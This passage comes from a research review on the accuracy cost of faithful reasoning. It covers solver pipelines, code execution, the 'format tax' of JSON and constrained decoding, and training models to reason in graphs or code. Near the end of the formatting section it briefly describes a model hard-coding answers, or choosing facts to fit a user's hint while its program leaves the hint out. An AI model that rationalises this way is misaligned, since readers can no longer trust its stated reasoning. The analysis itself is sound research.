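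This result is more convincing because the selection of problems should have favoured free-form reasoning. The problem set excludes every problem on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the prover's, which removed problems that were hard for a model to answer in prose. The pipeline's accuracy also fell with depth, because the model began to define predicates inconsistently, but it fell more slowly than that of free-form reasoning. At 14 to 17 steps, the pipeline retained 76.7% of the accuracy it had on the shortest problems, while free-form reasoning retained 62.2%.

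With solvers, open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters generally came close to GPT-5 on the standard datasets once they produced valid formulas. But the two smallest DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, almost never produced valid formulas. They repeatedly attempted to solve the problem in prose instead of translating it as instructed. Training a model to reason can therefore make it worse at following a pipeline's format, at least if the model is small.

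#### The 2023 pipelines on 2026 models

Solvers still helped cheaper models on some datasets in 2026. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. It also re-ran Logic-LM and LINC, the two main logic pipelines of 2023. The table shows averages over the five models. In "whole-problem translation", the model translates every premise and the conclusion into first-order logic, and a prover determines the answer. ProverQA consists of machine-generated stories with answers checked by a prover, and the problems used here need 6 to 9 steps.

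| Dataset | Free-form | Whole-problem translation | Cost | LINC | Logic-LM, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 77.5% | +3.4 | 78.0% | 83.1% |
| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 97.2% | −10.2 | 96.4% | 81.6% |
| ProverQA | 65.0% | 71.5% | −6.5 | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5% | 100.0% | −0.5 | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The free-form prompt called for only a short explanation, but with every method the models could also produce hidden reasoning before responding. This probably explains why prompting for an answer without any explanation worked about as well as the free-form prompt on FOLIO (80.0%) and ProverQA (65.4%).

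FOLIO and ProofWriter differ mainly in their language. FOLIO problems have varied sentences and few premises, whereas ProofWriter problems have many short, simple sentences. FOLIO is therefore harder to translate, while ProofWriter gives the prover more to do. Xu and colleagues found a similar split with GPT-4o, even when they told the free-form model which type of reasoning each problem required. The free-form model scored 71.1% on FOLIO, compared with 69.1% for the solver pipeline, and 52.5% on ProofWriter, compared with 94.7% for the pipeline. Their gains on DeepSeek-V3.1 are less reliable, because its chain-of-thought score on PrOntoQA was far below the 50% expected from guessing.

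The re-run of LINC tracks one pipeline's accuracy over three years on the same 182 FOLIO questions. With GPT-4 in 2023, LINC scored 72.5% and chain-of-thought scored 75.3%. Across the five newer models, LINC averaged 78.0% and chain-of-thought averaged 80.9%. Both methods gained about 5.5 points, so LINC still trailed by just under 3 points. LINC had earlier gone from a large lead with StarCoder+ to a small deficit with GPT-4, but that trend did not continue. The comparison is imperfect because both methods used majority voting in 2023, while the newer chain-of-thought baseline used a single answer. Majority voting might have improved that baseline and widened the gap.

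On ProofWriter, LINC's lead shrank from about 26 points to 9.4, even though the newer free-form baseline did not use majority voting. LINC's accuracy was already near 100% in 2023, so only free-form reasoning had much room to improve. The two studies drew different samples from the dataset, but sampling alone probably doesn't explain a change this large.

Logic-LM held up less well with newer models. They often responded to its original prompts by answering the question instead of translating it, so Canoğlu and Qara had to add stricter instructions. Its lead on FOLIO fell from 8.3 points with GPT-4 to 2.2, and its 11.6-point lead on ProofWriter became a 5.4-point deficit. The ProofWriter deficit is probably due to Logic-LM's rigid format rather than the task, since fewer of its programs ran than LINC's and the other pipelines scored above 93%. Because of the fallback, its leads on FOLIO and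 ProverQA overstate the solver's contribution.

Weaker models did not always gain from LINC either. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, giving LINC and chain-of-thought ten votes each. LINC was 3.4 to 20.1 points less accurate than chain-of-thought on FOLIO with all five models. Letting the model reason about each premise before translating it reduced the gap every time but never eliminated it.

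LINC's accuracy held up better than chain-of-thought's when Bansal and colleagues replaced nouns in 81 problems with implausible ones, which leaves the logic unchanged. LINC's accuracy changed by less than 5 points with every model, whereas chain-of-thought's fell by 26 points with Mistral-7B and 20 with Llama-3.1-8B, and barely changed with the other three. But chain-of-thought started so far ahead that it was still more accurate with all five models after the swap.

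### Accuracy from a partial guarantee

The most accurate system on FOLIO and ProverQA in the comparison by Canoğlu and Qara was their own hybrid, which averaged 88.4% and 78.8%. It uses the prover in a more limited way:

1. The model writes a series of deductions, each with the premises that support it, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain.
2. The system translates each deduction separately, and a prover checks whether its stated support implies it.
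3. If the model's verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to prove or disprove the conclusion from the premises and the deductions that passed. If it succeeds, the system changes the verdict.
4. If the verdict is "true" or "false", the system returns it unchanged.

Because of the last rule, most of the answers are not faithful by construction. The prover changed 63 of the 910 verdicts on FOLIO and got 57 of them right. The model's own verdicts made up about 93% of the hybrid's correct answers on FOLIO and about 81% on ProverQA.

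The design works because the models rarely called a true statement false or a false one true, but often stopped reasoning too early and answered "uncertain". On ProverQA, they did this for 47% of the statements that had a definite answer. The prover could often finish the proof. Translations that contradicted themselves, from which the prover could prove anything, caused 41 of the 52 wrong changes across the datasets.

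Canoğlu and Qara tried letting the prover overrule confident verdicts too, which might make the system more faithful. The prover overturned only about 13 of 2,500 and introduced more errors than it corrected. But not contradicting a verdict doesn't mean the prover has proved it. Whole-problem translation identified only 71% of the true statements in FOLIO and 62% of the false ones, usually answering "uncertain" for the rest. When it answered "false", it was right 98.8% of the time.

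Canoğlu and Qara recommend whole-problem translation for users who need a certificate and their hybrid for users who need accuracy. With the same models, whole-problem translation is 10.9 points less accurate than the hybrid on FOLIO and 7.2 points less accurate on ProverQA, but 0.4 points more accurate on ProofWriter. On FOLIO, it trails chain-of-thought by only 3.4 points. Pipelines that guarantee every answer should therefore be compared with systems that use a solver only when it helps, as well as with chain-of-thought.

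### Questions that depend on unstated knowledge

GPT-4o lost 54.4 points on EntailmentBank, by far the largest loss in He and Wang's comparison. EntailmentBank's science questions come with supporting facts, but the Prolog programs often left out rules that the wording only implied. GPT-4o also struggled to translate sentences with several clauses, such as one explaining that plants reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere when they absorb it. Prolog needs an explicit rule for each relation between the parts of such a sentence, even when a human reader would see the relation at once.

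Some of this loss is probably avoidable. The only pipeline tested on EntailmentBank was Prolog without a worked example, which was the weakest set-up on the other datasets. On ZebraLogic, adding an example roughly doubled Prolog's score, from 28.9% to 58.8%. The same improvement on EntailmentBank would still leave the pipeline more than 20 points behind.

Solvers can also work on specialised subject matter. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on matching patients to clinical trials, using a pipeline that passed the problem to Z3. The pipeline scored 82.3%. With a hint about the type of reasoning required, chain-of-thought scored 73.7% and answering without a request to reason scored 78.0%. Eligibility rules often consist of explicit conditions, such as an age range, which may make them easier to formalise than everyday explanations of how plants affect the air.

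There is the least evidence on stronger models for this kind of question. None of these studies repeated the StrategyQA test on which Codex lost 9.5 points, and none tested a reasoning model on EntailmentBank. Better models should write fewer invalid programs, but they may also recall more facts when they reason in prose.

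## Experiments that isolate the source of the loss

A solver pipeline differs from free-form reasoning in that the model writes in a formal language, a program does the calculating, and the reply has to fit a strict format. A gain or loss in overall accuracy doesn't show which of these differences caused it, so some researchers have varied one while holding the others fixed.

### Writing code and running it

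Tong and colleagues gave six models the same algorithmic problems and compared three routes to an answer:

- **Prose.** The model reasons in words, with code forbidden.
- **Simulated code.** The model writes a Python program, works through it in words and states the answer, all in one reply.
- **Executed code.** Python runs the program from the simulated route.

The second and third routes use the same program, so only execution can explain a difference in their results. The first and second differ mainly in whether the model works from a program, since it does all the calculating itself in both. The table groups the 1,113 problems by how quickly the work grows with input size.

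| Type of task | Problems | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Linear time | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Quadratic time | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| Hard optimisation, such as route planning | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Sorting, scheduling, cubic time and others | 106 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
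| All | 1,113 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |

Writing code and running it scored 31.6 points higher than reasoning in prose. Writing code without running it scored 0.15 points higher than prose, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61. In theory, this pattern should appear if the gain comes from execution. The pattern also held for each model. Code that the model simulated instead of running scored between 1.2 points below prose and 0.8 points above it, and running the code added at least 23 points over simulating it.

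The result also suggests that Codex did so badly in the older tests that removed the solver because it had to answer straight after writing its program. When Tong and colleagues let models work through the program before answering, they did as well with code as with prose.

Some features of the experiment limit how far it generalises. The zeros in the table are odd, because a Python program that sorts a list should rarely be wrong. They may reflect how the researchers read or scored the answers, and the tasks with zeros can't be used to compare the routes. The researchers also required JSON replies on every route, so even the prose wasn't completely free-form. And all the tasks have exact answers that a program can compute, which is where an interpreter helps most.

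Tong and colleagues also tested whether programs leave out useful information that prose would contain. They had models translate their programs into prose, then gave the models the question with either the translation or their original prose reasoning. In the main test, the models did about equally well with either. In a follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with the translations. It scored 32.7% with the question alone, 55.7% with its original prose, and between 42.4% and 50.0% with translated code, depending on how many examples the translator saw. The scores were lower with translated code either because the programs omitted useful information or because the translation lost it.

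#### Frontier models

The evidence on stronger models is harder to interpret because the number of scored answers differs between routes. Tong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a subset of 350 problems. For Opus 4.6, they scored 330 prose answers, 158 simulated ones and 138 executed ones. The table shows the reported accuracy and the accuracy if every missing answer counts as wrong.

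| Model | Prose | Simulated | Executed | Prose, missing = wrong | Simulated, missing = wrong | Executed, missing = wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% | 49.7% | 33.1% | 30.6% |

For GPT-5.4, executing code still beats prose by 7 to 11 points. For Opus 4.6, executed code is either 25 points ahead of prose or 19 behind, so that comparison is largely inconclusive. The smaller gain for GPT-5.4 fits the expectation that better models make fewer mistakes when they calculate for themselves.

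Of the programs that failed in the main experiment, 70% ran normally but returned a wrong answer, 9% had syntax errors, and the rest crashed or ran out of time. An interpreter removes calculation errors, and most of the remaining failures are programs that do the wrong thing.

### Code and prose under tight token limits

Reasoning models can use thousands of tokens on one question, so developers may want to cap token use. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning in code or in prose works better under a cap. They had GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 reason about maths in code only, in natural-language comments only, in both, in ordinary chain-of-thought, or not at all. They measured how many tokens each model normally used in each condition, then limited the model to between 10% and 70% of that number. In the code condition, they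 took the answer from the program's output.

Gemini 3 Flash scored much higher in code than in comments when its tokens were limited. With 30% of its usual tokens, it scored 43% in code and 0% in comments. With 50%, it scored 47% in code and 0% in comments. But Grok 4.1 scored 90% in both at the 30% limit, so the advantage of code depends on the model. Mixing code and comments never produced the best score.

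Su and colleagues suggest that half-finished code preserves more meaning than half-finished prose. A simpler explanation may be that most of the correct answers come from programs short enough to finish, since a program that stops midway usually won't run. The limits are also set relative to the usual length of each format, so a 30% limit can allow very different numbers of tokens for programs and prose. The scores are consistent with a test of only about 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

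The more useful finding for judging pipelines is that truncation sharply lowers the accuracy of prose reasoning. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with chain-of-thought and 53% with no explicit reasoning. A free-form baseline that keeps hitting its token limit can therefore make almost any alternative look accurate. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran into this problem when measuring the effect of JSON on Qwen3-8B. The model normally scores about 92% on GSM8K, but its free-form accuracy was 27.2% because Verma had left thinking mode on and the token limit cut off the reasoning before the answer.

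### The format tax

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported a significant decline in reasoning when models had to reply in formats such as JSON or XML, with stricter restrictions tending to do more harm. Classification sometimes improved, perhaps because a short list of permitted answers prevents some mistakes. When the model answered in prose and a second step converted the answer to the required format, accuracy was nearly the same as in unrestricted prose.

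Kurt's *Say What You Mean* disputed all three evaluations behind the finding. Kurt was writing for .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation and so had an interest in the result. But the central complaint, that the constrained and unconstrained conditions were not comparable, was reasonable, and later experiments tried to match the conditions more closely.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran the largest of these. They define the tax as

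format tax = free-form performance − performance in the required format

The study tested ten models on four tasks with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Three of the tasks had right answers: competition maths, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and ZebraLogic puzzles. The fourth was open-ended writing.

A JSON reply is not faithful by construction, because the model still writes the answer itself with the question in its context. The format tax is therefore only part of the accuracy loss, and a faithful pipeline may incur it on top of whatever accuracy it loses by making the answer depend on the steps.

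#### How constrained decoding works

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, enforce it while the model writes, or do both. Enforcement uses constrained decoding. Let *h* be the text so far, *x* a possible next token and *G* the grammar. The model's probabilities become

*p*(*x* | *h*, *G*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *h*) × **1**[*x* is valid under *G*]

The last factor is 1 for tokens the grammar allows and 0 for all others. If a JSON reply has to start with a brace and the model gives the brace a probability of 20%, the rule raises that to 100%.

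The rule checks only the next token, which can distort the result. Suppose a reply has two tokens, and the model starts with A or B with equal probability. After A, it continues validly 1% of the time, and after B, 99%. Without constraints, 99% of the model's valid replies would start with B. Constrained decoding allows both first tokens and then forces a valid second one, so half of the replies start with A. Researchers had developed several methods to correct this distortion, assuming that it causes most of the lost accuracy.

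#### The request and the enforcement

The table shows the accuracy loss that Lee and colleagues measured with the models' thinking modes off, averaged over formats and over the three tasks with right answers. A negative number means the formats improved accuracy on average.

| Model | Free-form | Tax, format requested | Tax, format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | +5.8 | +8.0 |
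| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | +3.5 | +6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | +3.4 | +4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | +4.9 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | −2.5 | +15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | −1.2 | −1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | −2.5 | −4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models (the first six rows) lost accuracy when the prompt only requested a format, while the three newer closed models did not. To separate the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts on the open-weight models with and without constrained decoding. The request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6, even though enforcement raised the share of replies in the right format from 56% to 92%.

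A plausible reason for the accuracy loss is that formats make models write less. In 71% of pairs, the formatted reply was shorter than the free-form reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers most often changed from right to wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer.

Scoring errors can also inflate the measured tax. Lee and colleagues first extracted the maths answers with a fixed program, which missed many correct ones inside unfamiliar markup. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, the average tax on maths fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

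Enforcing a format sometimes reduces accuracy substantially. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on the maths problems when the researchers enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. Enforcing JSON did not cause this failure, possibly because OpenAI trained the model mainly on JSON. With one prompt, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%.

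Verma found nearly the opposite of the average result on 200 GSM8K questions, with thinking turned off:

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON improved accuracy for two of the three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy for all three, including a 25-point drop for Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment is much smaller than Lee and colleagues', but a loss that large is hard to dismiss, so the average loss of 1.6 points is not a reliable guide to how much a particular model will lose.

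### Whether enforcement itself does harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argued that enforcement does no harm if everything else stays the same. Their proof is short. Fix the prompt and the reasoning, and consider only the final answer. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without constraints. At each token of that answer, let *Z* be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens. Constrained decoding divides by *Z* at each step, so the probability becomes

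*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

No *Z* exceeds 1, so the result is at least *P*, provided that the grammar permits the correct answer.

This is compatible with the distortion described above. In the two-token example, enforcement raises the probability of the valid reply starting with A from 0.5% to 50%, and that of the valid reply starting with B from 49.5% to 50%. Both increase because the added probability comes from invalid replies. Enforcement therefore helps whichever reply is correct, though much less if it is the one starting with B.

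However, the proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover a grammar that applies while the model reasons. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such a grammar could help or hurt. They also count a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, which makes enforcement look better.

This scoring has a large effect in their experiments on eleven open models. When the prompt requested JSON, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K without enforcement and 86.7% with it. The model could evidently do the maths, but only 0.2% of its unenforced replies met the format. Some models wrapped correct JSON in code-block markers, which the researchers counted as a failure. Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers in the wrong format, so their results are a better measure of reasoning.

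A clearer comparison keeps enforcement on and changes where the reasoning goes. The task was to join the last letters of four names. Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text and put only the answer in JSON. For Qwen3.5-27B, the scores were 93.3% and 95.7%. Both conditions used enforcement, so enforcement can't fully explain the loss. Putting the reasoning inside the JSON field seems to have hurt Llama3-8B, the weaker model.

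Grammars can also contain information about the answer. When Nguyen and colleagues required answers of exactly four letters, Llama3-8B's accuracy with free reasoning rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one sample, the model correctly listed the letters *o*, *y*, *a* and *a*, then wrote "oya". With the length fixed, it wrote "oyaa". The constraint made the answer match the steps, though it would also force a four-letter answer after bad reasoning.

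Enforcing a grammar may do little harm when the grammar permits what the model would have written anyway, but sometimes do great harm when it doesn't. This would reconcile the results. It would explain the collapse of GPT-5.4 nano on XML and may explain Verma's result for Llama-3.1-8B. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

### Simple and complicated formats

A long list of formatting instructions might lower accuracy even if the model could reply in prose. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested this with a prose prompt that asked for the same things as the JSON prompt, including a restatement of the problem, the known values and a check of each step. The table shows accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems from a competition maths dataset.

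| Model | Short prose prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions cost the two weaker models 8 to 9 points, and putting the reply in JSON cost them another 19 to 28.

Truncation again caused much of the loss for Haiku 4.5, whose JSON replies hit the 2,048-token limit 49% of the time. With a limit four times as high, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, leaving a gap of 4.7 points. The smaller gap is also easier to reconcile with the work of Lee and colleagues, who found no accuracy loss for Haiku 4.5 with much simpler formats. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely improved the model's accuracy.

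Fan then varied the complexity of the format. Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3% with a single reasoning field, 86.0% with a list of steps and 55.3% with the full version. Accuracy also fell when the format left no room for reasoning, as theory predicts. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in prose and 58.7% with one reasoning field, but 17.0% when the JSON contained only the answer. GPT-4o mini fell to 10% when Fan forced it to submit its answer through a function call, which in practice left no text for reasoning.

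Fan argues that format constraints also reduce strong models' accuracy when a task is hard enough for them. With JSON output, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME, a competition for strong secondary school students, and lost 4.0 points on GPQA. Neither loss is statistically significant alone. Combining them gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose that analysis after seeing the data. With extended thinking, the AIME gap shrank to 2.3 points.

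The claim that Sonnet 4.6 is immune is also doubtful. When Fan repeated the test of the full format, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% the first time. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model. But Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, so it is at least as plausible that the complicated format lowered its accuracy.

### Structured self-reflection

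A format can also restrict what a model can write about its own mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B answer HotpotQA questions, reflect on its failed attempts and try again. The model reflected in free text in one condition, while in the other, constrained decoding made it pick one of five error types and write a rule for correcting the error.

Accuracy on 100 questions fell from 50% with free text to 38% with the structured version. The structured version missed 23 questions that free text got right and got 11 right that free text missed, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.059). Zhou had also selected the questions based on earlier results with free-text reflection, keeping 55 that it solved after at least one failure and 45 that it never solved.

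The reflections followed the required structure perfectly, but most misdiagnosed the error. In 96 of 100 first reflections, the model gave the formatting of its answer as the cause. For 58 questions, it repeated this diagnosis on every attempt, even when it had looked in the wrong paragraph. Zhou attributes this to the effort of satisfying the format. But "formatting mismatch" was one of the five options, and no condition offered the same options without enforcement, so the list of options may have caused the pattern instead.

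### Reasoning first and formatting second

The most reliable remedy for the format tax is to let the model reason freely and apply the format afterwards. Researchers have implemented this in several ways:

- **Two calls.** The model answers in prose, and a second call rewrites the answer in the required format. For the open-weight models of Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved on formatting in a single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and made 2 worse.
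- **Thinking.** The model uses its thinking mode before it writes the formatted reply. This improved 43 of the 72 comparisons and made 11 worse. It did not reliably help with writing.
- **Two phases in one reply.** Fan had models solve the problem in prose and then restate the solution in JSON. Haiku 4.5 recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini 87%.
- **A switch during generation.** In a method from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and constrained decoding starts there. CRANE works on a similar principle.

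If the format exists only so that other software can read the answer, this solves most of the problem. The software needs only the answer field, so it doesn't matter where the reasoning took place.

Letting a model reason before it writes the program recovers accuracy by moving the reasoning out of the constrained trace and into free-form text, which matters a great deal for a pipeline meant to be faithful. In the school-bus example, the model can work out the 8 in prose and then write either `math.ceil(300 / 40)` or `answer = 8`. Both programs count as correct, but only the first shows how the 8 was calculated. Recent reasoning models seldom hard-code an answer, but this remedy does nothing to discourage it.

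A program can also do real calculation and still be a rationalisation. Suppose a user hints that pears sink, and the model agrees in its free reasoning. It can then write a program that gives pears a density slightly above that of water, from which the solver concludes that pears sink. That conclusion follows from the stated facts, so the pipeline is faithful by construction. But the model chose the facts to fit the conclusion, and the program omits the hint that caused this.

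How the model found its solution matters little when the reader only wants to know whether the answer follows from premises they can check. Readers can check a mathematical proof without knowing how it was discovered, and a timetable that satisfies every listed constraint is fine even if the model first found it by guessing. The model's route to the solution matters much more when the reader wants to know why it gave the answer, for example whether a hint or a bias influenced it. The free-form text might reveal that, but it isn't guaranteed to, and the pipeline was built to avoid relying on such text.

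The second step may also do more than formatting. In Lee and colleagues' two-call method, the second call receives the original task as well as the first answer. With thinking on, OLMo 3 7B scored 15 points higher on GPQA with two calls than with free-form output. Reformatting alone could not produce that gain unless the original answers were hard to score, so the second call may have completed or corrected the first answer. In that case, its output can differ from the earlier reasoning, and a reader can't assume that either text alone explains the answer.

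Accuracy recovered by letting the model reason before it writes the constrained trace counts as reducing the accuracy loss from faithful reasoning only if the trace still determines the answer in a way the reader cares about. The experiments on formats did not test this. Editing the trace can show whether the answer depends on it, but a program that only states `answer = 8` would also pass that test, because changing the 8 changes the answer. Hiding the problem's values until the program runs is a stricter test, because the model then has to leave the calculation to the program.

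## Training models to reason in a constrained form

Developers train reasoning models to write long prose, but most comparisons then ask those models to write programs or formulas instead. Any loss of accuracy could come from the constrained form or from a lack of training in it. Several groups have tried to distinguish these causes by training models to reason in a constrained form. Their models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and few of the experiments include an equally well-trained prose model.

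### Computational graphs

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained models to write a computational graph instead of prose. Each node is either a number from the question or an operation on earlier nodes. Suppose Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. A simplified graph for the total is:

```
april = 48
two   = 2
may   = april / two
total = april + may
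```

A program works through the nodes in order and returns the value of the last one, 72. The model never states an answer itself, so the design is faithful by construction.

Training had two stages. The model first imitated reference graphs, which GPT-4o had written for the maths problems. The last node had to be an operation, so a graph could not simply state the answer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 graphs for each problem, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. For maths, the score had three parts:

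- **Validity.** A well-formed graph earned 2 points and a malformed one lost 2.
- **Correctness.** The right answer earned 3 points, an answer within 10% earned 1, and one within 20% earned half a point.
- **Overlap.** Each value that also appeared in the reference graph earned 1 point.

The table shows averages over four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The supervised prose models learned to imitate written solutions, while the models in the "Prose, RL" column learned through ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers in the right format. iGSM consists of machine-generated word problems with many irrelevant quantities, and MATH of competition problems for secondary school students.

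| Dataset | Prose, supervised | Prose, RL | Graph, supervised | Graph, RL | Cost against better prose method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ (altered GSM8K) | 24% | 8% | 33% | 35% | −11 |
| iGSM | 49% | 32% | 47% | 59% | −10 |
| MATH | 40% | 61% | 14% | 19% | +42 |
| EntailmentBank | 4% | 0% | 9% | 13% | −9 |
| ProofWriter | 48% | 10% | 48% | 61% | −13 |

Models that reasoned in graphs scored higher than models that reasoned in prose on every dataset except MATH, but the prose baselines were weak. On iGSM, prose models trained with reinforcement learning did worse than models trained to answer immediately, which scored 44%. The graph models had a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, and the prose models apparently did not. Graph models beat supervised prose models on iGSM by 10 points on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, which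 scored 57% with graphs and 21% with prose. The other three models gained only 1 to 3 points.

The ProofWriter and EntailmentBank scores give the share of proofs that exactly match a reference proof, not the share of correct answers. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, the graph models' training rewarded them for matching the reference's facts and steps. In a separate test that scored only the answers, Qwen3-4B got 92% of ProofWriter questions right before training, and executing its graphs after training gave 99%.

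GSM8K+ keeps the original questions but changes the meaning of the four arithmetic symbols in each one. A plus sign might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". Senatorov and colleagues made this change so that memorised answers would be wrong, but it also favours graph models. They can ignore the new rules because the reference graphs stay the same and the executor applies the rules, while a model that reasons in prose has to apply them itself at every step.

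Qwen3-4B seems not to have followed the rules. In one experiment, it had to state an answer after its graph. Only 0.2% of these stated answers were right, but 42% matched the answer to the unaltered question. Executing the graphs gave the right answer 44% of the time. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model was reproducing memorised answers. It may instead have written an ordinary graph and calculated the result with ordinary arithmetic.

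The graphs were often much shorter than the prose from ordinary reinforcement learning. The largest difference was on iGSM, where Qwen3-4B used about 6.1 times as many tokens with prose (1,423) as with graphs (233). But prose from supervised training took only 112 tokens on iGSM and was almost as accurate as the graphs (65% compared with 66%).

### Why graphs fail on MATH

On MATH, models trained to write graphs scored lower than even those trained to answer with no steps, which scored 26%. Senatorov and colleagues attribute this partly to memorisation. They tested how well a model could predict the text of a problem, first alone and then after another problem from the same dataset. The added example normally makes the text easier to predict, so if it makes the text harder to predict, the model has probably seen the problem before. The test flagged 46% of MATH problems for Qwen3-4B, compared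 with 15% for an older model whose training data predates the dataset. Models could therefore be reproducing prose solutions they remember, which don't help them write a graph.

This probably explains only part of the gap. The test flagged more MATH problems for Falcon 3 3B (71%) than for any other model, but Falcon lost 44 points by using graphs, while Qwen3-4B lost 55.

The graph format is a more likely cause. It allows only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and remainders, so a model cannot use it to loop over cases, compare numbers or solve for an unknown. The model has to reduce the problem to arithmetic before it writes the graph, and the format has no place to write out that work. A correct graph usually exists, because the test problems have reference graphs too, but finding it can be as hard as solving the problem.

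Qwen3-4B's results before training support this explanation. When it wrote a graph and then an answer, 89% of its stated answers were right, but executing the graphs gave the right answer only 14% of the time. It could find most answers from memory or by reasoning outside the graph, but it usually couldn't express the calculation as a graph. After training, its graphs were right 29% of the time and its stated answers 30%. The gap closed mainly because the stated answers became much worse, even though the reward in this experiment included points for stating the right answer.

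The models had mostly learned the format. For three of the four models, at most 3% of failures on MATH came from invalid graphs, and more than 70% came from wrong operations or formulas.

### Reasoning in code

Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, gave their model much more freedom. Their method, THINC, has the model write a short plan in prose and then work only in Python. The model writes a block of code, sees the output, and repeats this until it is ready to answer.

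One problem from the 2026 AIME competition is to count the integers up to 100 that equal *a* + *b* + *ab* for two different positive integers *a* and *b*. The model rewrote the expression as (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) − 1 in its plan. Its first block of code looped over pairs of numbers and counted 70 values. Four more blocks checked the count in other ways, and the model answered 70. The graph format has no loops, so it would not allow this approach.

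Hwang and colleagues started with the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They first trained it to imitate 12,200 code-based solutions from a 27-billion-parameter model, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition maths problems.

| Model | Form of reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Prose | 65.0% |
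| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Prose, with Python available | 62.6% |
| THINC-4B, supervised stage only | Code | 48.1% |
| THINC-4B, after reinforcement learning | Code | 78.1% |
| ASTER-4B | Alternating prose and code | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Prose | 75.2% |

After the supervised stage, reasoning in code was 17 points less accurate than the original model's reasoning in prose. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy by 30 points. An experiment that stopped before reinforcement learning would have shown a large loss of accuracy, so at least some measured losses may come from too little training.

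The final model also scored 2.9 points higher than a prose model with almost 60 times as many parameters. That lead is well within the margin of error, and the limit of 32,000 tokens per problem for each model may have cut off some of the larger model's reasoning.

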